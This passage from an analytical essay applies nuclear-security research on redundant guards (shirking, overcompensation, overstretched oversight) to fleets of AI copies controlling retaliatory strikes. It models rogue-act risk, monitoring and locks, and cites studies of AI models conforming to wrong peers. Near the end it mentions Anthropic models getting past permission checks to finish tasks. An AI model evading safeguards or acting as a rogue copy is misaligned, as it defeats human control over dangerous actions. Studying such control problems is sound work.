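Backups can also cause the act they are meant to prevent. Downer notes that Sagan found, in a 1993 book, that false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network had nearly triggered nuclear wars.

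Guards, unlike engines, know about one another. Sagan uses the term *social shirking* for people becoming less careful because they expect others to make up for it. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. Switches installed upside down apparently caused the crash, but a smaller group of reviewers might have missed them too.

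In Sagan's third mechanism, *overcompensation*, the people in charge take more risks because the system seems safer. After American law required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, child poisonings rose because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Sagan's main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Four managers at Thiokol, which made the booster, had at first supported delaying the launch. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first did not, but the cold disabled both rings.

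Other explanations of the Challenger decision put less weight on the backup. The official inquiry emphasized pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasized an engineering culture that accepted risks unless someone could prove they were extreme. Sagan's reading explains why the managers felt able to launch, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

### How strong the effects are

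Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Whether more guards help depends on how much each guard's performance changes as others are added, and nobody had published data on that.

To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn kept the 75% figure but assumed that each added guard lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current value. If one successful guard is enough, the two assumptions give these results.

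| Guards | Effectiveness of the force if each loses 15 points | Effectiveness if each loses 15% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The best number of guards is two under Sagan's assumption, and a force of six is useless. Under Bunn's assumption, the best number is five, and effectiveness declines slowly after that. Bunn considers his pattern more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, so the people who run them evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the others useless.

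Bunn also gives reasons why adding guards might make each guard perform better. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. With more guards, a site can also require two people for critical tasks. But Bunn adds problems with expanding the force that Sagan left out, such as guards tired from longer hours and rushed hiring with weaker background checks.

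*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and supported two of them. Common-mode faults reduced security, while shirking wasted effort and made those faults worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to one.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, which Ghaffarzadegan sets out in a conference version. The simulation starts with eight guards where ten are needed, and managers keep hiring while security seems too low. For common-mode faults, the managers can properly supervise only ten guards. Once the force reaches twelve, each guard is 20 times as likely to be an infiltrator as in a force of ten. Infiltrators strengthen the attackers, security falls, and the managers respond by hiring more guards. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow with the force, security recovered.

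The simulation assumes that shirking never reduces a guard's effectiveness below 55%. Enough hiring can then always make up for it, though it takes about 17 guards to do the work of ten. If effectiveness could fall to zero, as Sagan assumed, shirking alone could cause a backfire, so the simulation doesn't settle how dangerous shirking is.

### Whether AI copies leave the work to others

Economists study shirking with the *volunteer's dilemma*. Each of *N* people can pay a cost, *K*, to secure a benefit, *U*, for everyone, and one volunteer is enough. Let *h* be the chance that a person holds back. In equilibrium, volunteering and holding back are equally attractive, so the cost of volunteering must equal the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else volunteers:

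*K* = *Uh*ᴺ⁻¹.

If a volunteer's loss (*K*) is a tenth of the benefit (*U*), each of two people volunteers 90% of the time, and at least one does so 99% of the time. With ten people, each volunteers only 23% of the time, and the chance that anyone does falls to 92%. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) shows that this chance approaches 1 − *K*/*U*, or 90% here, as the group grows. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments with people find individuals volunteering less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but typically don't find the predicted rise in how often groups fail.

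A copy would face this dilemma only if it had information about the others and an aversion to carrying out a strike itself. Training might create that aversion, for example by teaching the copy to avoid causing harm whenever someone else could do the job. No public study has tested this in a retaliatory system, but several have tested whether AI models help a group when doing so leaves them worse off.

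Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found little sign of shirking in the five models they tested. Six players each held 40 units and could contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, they might lose whatever they had kept. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. No model consistently free-rode, even when its five partners were programmed to contribute the maximum and the group would reach the target without it. A copy with such fixed habits might retaliate whether or not it knew of other copies.

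Results from another game vary more between models. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let each agent either keep a reward or pay to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's task. As groups grew from two agents to ten, the share of the time Muse Spark 1.1 paid fell from 47.8% to 17.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stayed near 96%. Only one agent could uncover each danger, so nobody could rely on a backup, and the drop therefore isn't quite shirking in Sagan's sense. The group succeeded only if every agent chose correctly, which may have made each payment seem less worthwhile in a larger group.

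Copies might also give up a correct judgement because others disagree. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated reviewers had agreed on a wrong answer. With two reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of programming tasks fell from 100% to 23%, although its private reasoning was still valid 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in, even with five reviewers. Reviewers from the model's own family had more influence than a mixed group. The study can't distinguish shirking from conformity, but either could affect how a fleet behaves. A susceptible copy might fail to retaliate if the other copies wrongly reported no attack, or join a rogue strike if they wrongly reported one.

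Shirking has to be fairly strong before an extra copy makes retaliation less likely. If two copies each have a 50% chance of retaliating, adding a third lowers the overall chance of retaliation only if every copy's chance drops below 37%. If six copies each start at 50%, the threshold for adding a seventh is about 45%.

A copy that holds back also commits fewer rogue acts. Suppose every copy holds back half the time because others are present, in real attacks and false alarms alike. Then *s* falls to 0.25 and *r* to 0.005, the best number of copies rises to 14, and the margin falls from 0.926 to 0.914. The owner loses little if extra copies are cheap and don't make each copy hold back even more.

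Bunn wanted data from mock attacks on nuclear sites, in which guards and attackers use harmless weapons. An owner of AI copies could test for shirking much more cheaply by telling some copies that they are alone and others that they are one of a hundred, then comparing their responses to the same simulated attack. As with the guards, the results would be less useful if the copies knew they were being tested.

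### When oversight doesn't grow with the fleet

The closest AI equivalent of Ghaffarzadegan's overstretched managers would be a fixed team of people who review what the copies do. If the team divides its time evenly, each of *n* copies gets 1/*n* of its attention. Suppose that a copy with the whole team's attention has a 0.2% chance of going rogue in a year, and that the chance rises in proportion as attention falls. Then

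*r* = 0.002*n*,

and the deterrent margin becomes (1 − 0.002*n*)ⁿ − *q*ⁿ. The next table compares it with the running example, keeping *s* at 0.5.

| Copies | Rogue chance per copy | Chance of a rogue act in a year | Margin if *r* = 0.002*n* | Margin if *r* stays at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.498 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.857 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 0.920 | 0.920 |
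| 6 | 1.2% | 7.0% | 0.915 | 0.926 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 12% | 0.875 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 18% | 0.816 | 0.903 |
| 20 | 4.0% | 56% | 0.442 | 0.818 |

The best number is now five instead of six. A sixth copy still adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of retaliation, but it adds 2.1 points to the chance of a rogue act, twice as much as before. About half of those 2.1 points come from the new copy and the rest from the other five, which now get less attention.

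The larger difference is in how far the margin falls when there are too many copies. As long as the chances are small, doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the risk, because the average number of rogue acts is 0.002*n*². An owner might test one closely watched copy, find that *r* is 0.2% and assume it will stay there as copies are added. That owner would choose eight copies and expect a margin of 0.980, but the true margin would be 0.875, lower than with four copies.

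Doubling the review team would halve *r* at every fleet size. The best number of copies would go back up to six, with a margin of 0.949. If the team grew in proportion to the fleet, *r* would stay fixed and the earlier formulas would apply again. Automated monitoring could make that growth affordable, though monitors built on the same model might miss the same things the copies miss.

A quorum also helps. With *r* = 0.002*n* and two votes required, ten copies are best, giving a margin of 0.973. But if the rule requires a fixed share of copies to agree, adding copies no longer always makes the system safer. At 100 copies, *r* would reach 20%, and a quorum of 20 would produce a wrongful strike in about 54% of years.

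The owner might also overcompensate by deliberately relaxing the checks. An owner with six copies might skip a round of testing because one more faulty copy seems to matter less. That reasoning is sound for faults that stop a copy retaliating, since the others can cover for it, but they can't cover for a copy that goes rogue. If an owner doubled the fleet from three copies to six and let *r* rise from 1% to more than about 2.5%, the margin would be smaller than before. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan similarly warns that helping new nuclear powers make their weapons safer could backfire because of what it might lead them to believe.

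Each copy's chance of a rogue act, *r*, may not rise with the number of copies, *n*. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine AI models made public promises and then had a chance to break them. As groups grew from three agents to ten, the rate of broken promises showed no trend in one game and fell by 8.6 percentage points in another. Copies might lower *r* by watching one another, much as Bunn's larger guard force can keep two people on each critical task. If *r* fell in proportion to 1/*n*, the fleet's total risk would stay roughly constant as copies were added. An owner would therefore have to measure whether the management problem in the *r* = 0.002*n* example applies to their fleet.

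### How a rival responds to a larger fleet

An attacker can also change *s*. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to using methods designed for engineered systems on terrorism, because terrorists can research their options before choosing one. A rival planning a first strike could do the same. It might simply aim at the building if there were only one copy, but ten identical copies in ten places would give it reason to spend more on finding a flaw that disables all of them.

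If each added copy raises the rival's chance of finding such a flaw by one percentage point, the best number of copies in the running example falls from six to five, and the margin falls from 0.926 to 0.871. The one-point figure is a guess. Finding the flaw might take the same effort however many copies there are, in which case adding copies would change only the rival's motive.

A rival might also attack before all the copies are installed. Three copies deter a rival whose gain from attacking is 0.8 times its loss from retaliation, but two do not. If that rival sees a third copy being installed, it has a reason to attack at once. The owner could shorten this period by switching on all the copies together, though the weapons and connections they need might take longer to build.

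Cold War experience suggests that a force, once built, can discourage a first strike. As Scouras recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union each had bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and neither could be confident of destroying all three at once. Strategists thought that this nearly eliminated the incentive to strike first. Their reasoning depended on each side having three different kinds of force, which a fleet of identical copies would lack.

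### Readiness and caution in the same copy

*s* and *r* can also move together when the owner changes how a copy works. In 1961, the United States began keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that an enemy couldn't destroy them on the ground. This made retaliation more certain, but it also made accidents more likely. The flights stopped in 1968 after several accidents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016). In the last one, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in the bombs exploded, scattering plutonium.

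Podvig (2014) accepts that readiness and safety conflict "only to a certain extent", and argues that a country could in theory build a force that deters reliably and is immune to accidents. An AI copy with better judgement, meaning it is better at telling an attack from an accident, can have both a higher *s* and a lower *r*. But for a given quality of judgement, the owner has to choose how much evidence a copy needs before it strikes.

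The earlier example with alarm scores shows the effect of that choice. Suppose each copy has a 52.5% chance of surviving an attack with everything it needs to strike, and faces one false alarm a year. Raising the score at which it strikes lowers both *r* and *s*.

| Score needed to strike | *r* | *s* | Best number of copies | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 52% | 4 | 0.761 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 50% | 6 | 0.926 |
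| 3.09 | 0.1% | 43% | 11 | 0.987 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 32% | 21 | 0.998 |

If the copies err independently, the owner does best to make each one very cautious and keep more of them. Extra copies can make up for a lower *s*, but they add to the harm from a higher *r*. Having all the copies read the same sensors would undermine this plan. If they always reached the same score, no number of copies could raise the chance of retaliation above 61% at the strictest setting.

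Locks involve the same choice. Suppose a lock stops 99 out of 100 rogue attempts but also blocks one out of 10 proper retaliations. If each copy's lock fails separately, *s* falls to 0.45 and *r* to 0.01%, and 15 copies give a margin of 0.998. If all the locks depend on one code from headquarters, and one attack in ten prevents the code from arriving, the margin can't exceed about 0.899. The owner would then do better with six unlocked copies.

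A lock may also stop fewer rogue acts than its designer expects. Norman adds a fourth mechanism to Sagan's three, namely that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their jobs, for instance by propping locked doors open with waste baskets. The Anthropic models that got around permission checks seem to have acted similarly, since they were trying to finish a user's task. If a copy got past its lock in one out of ten rogue attempts, its yearly chance of a rogue act would be about 0.11%, eleven times what the owner expected.
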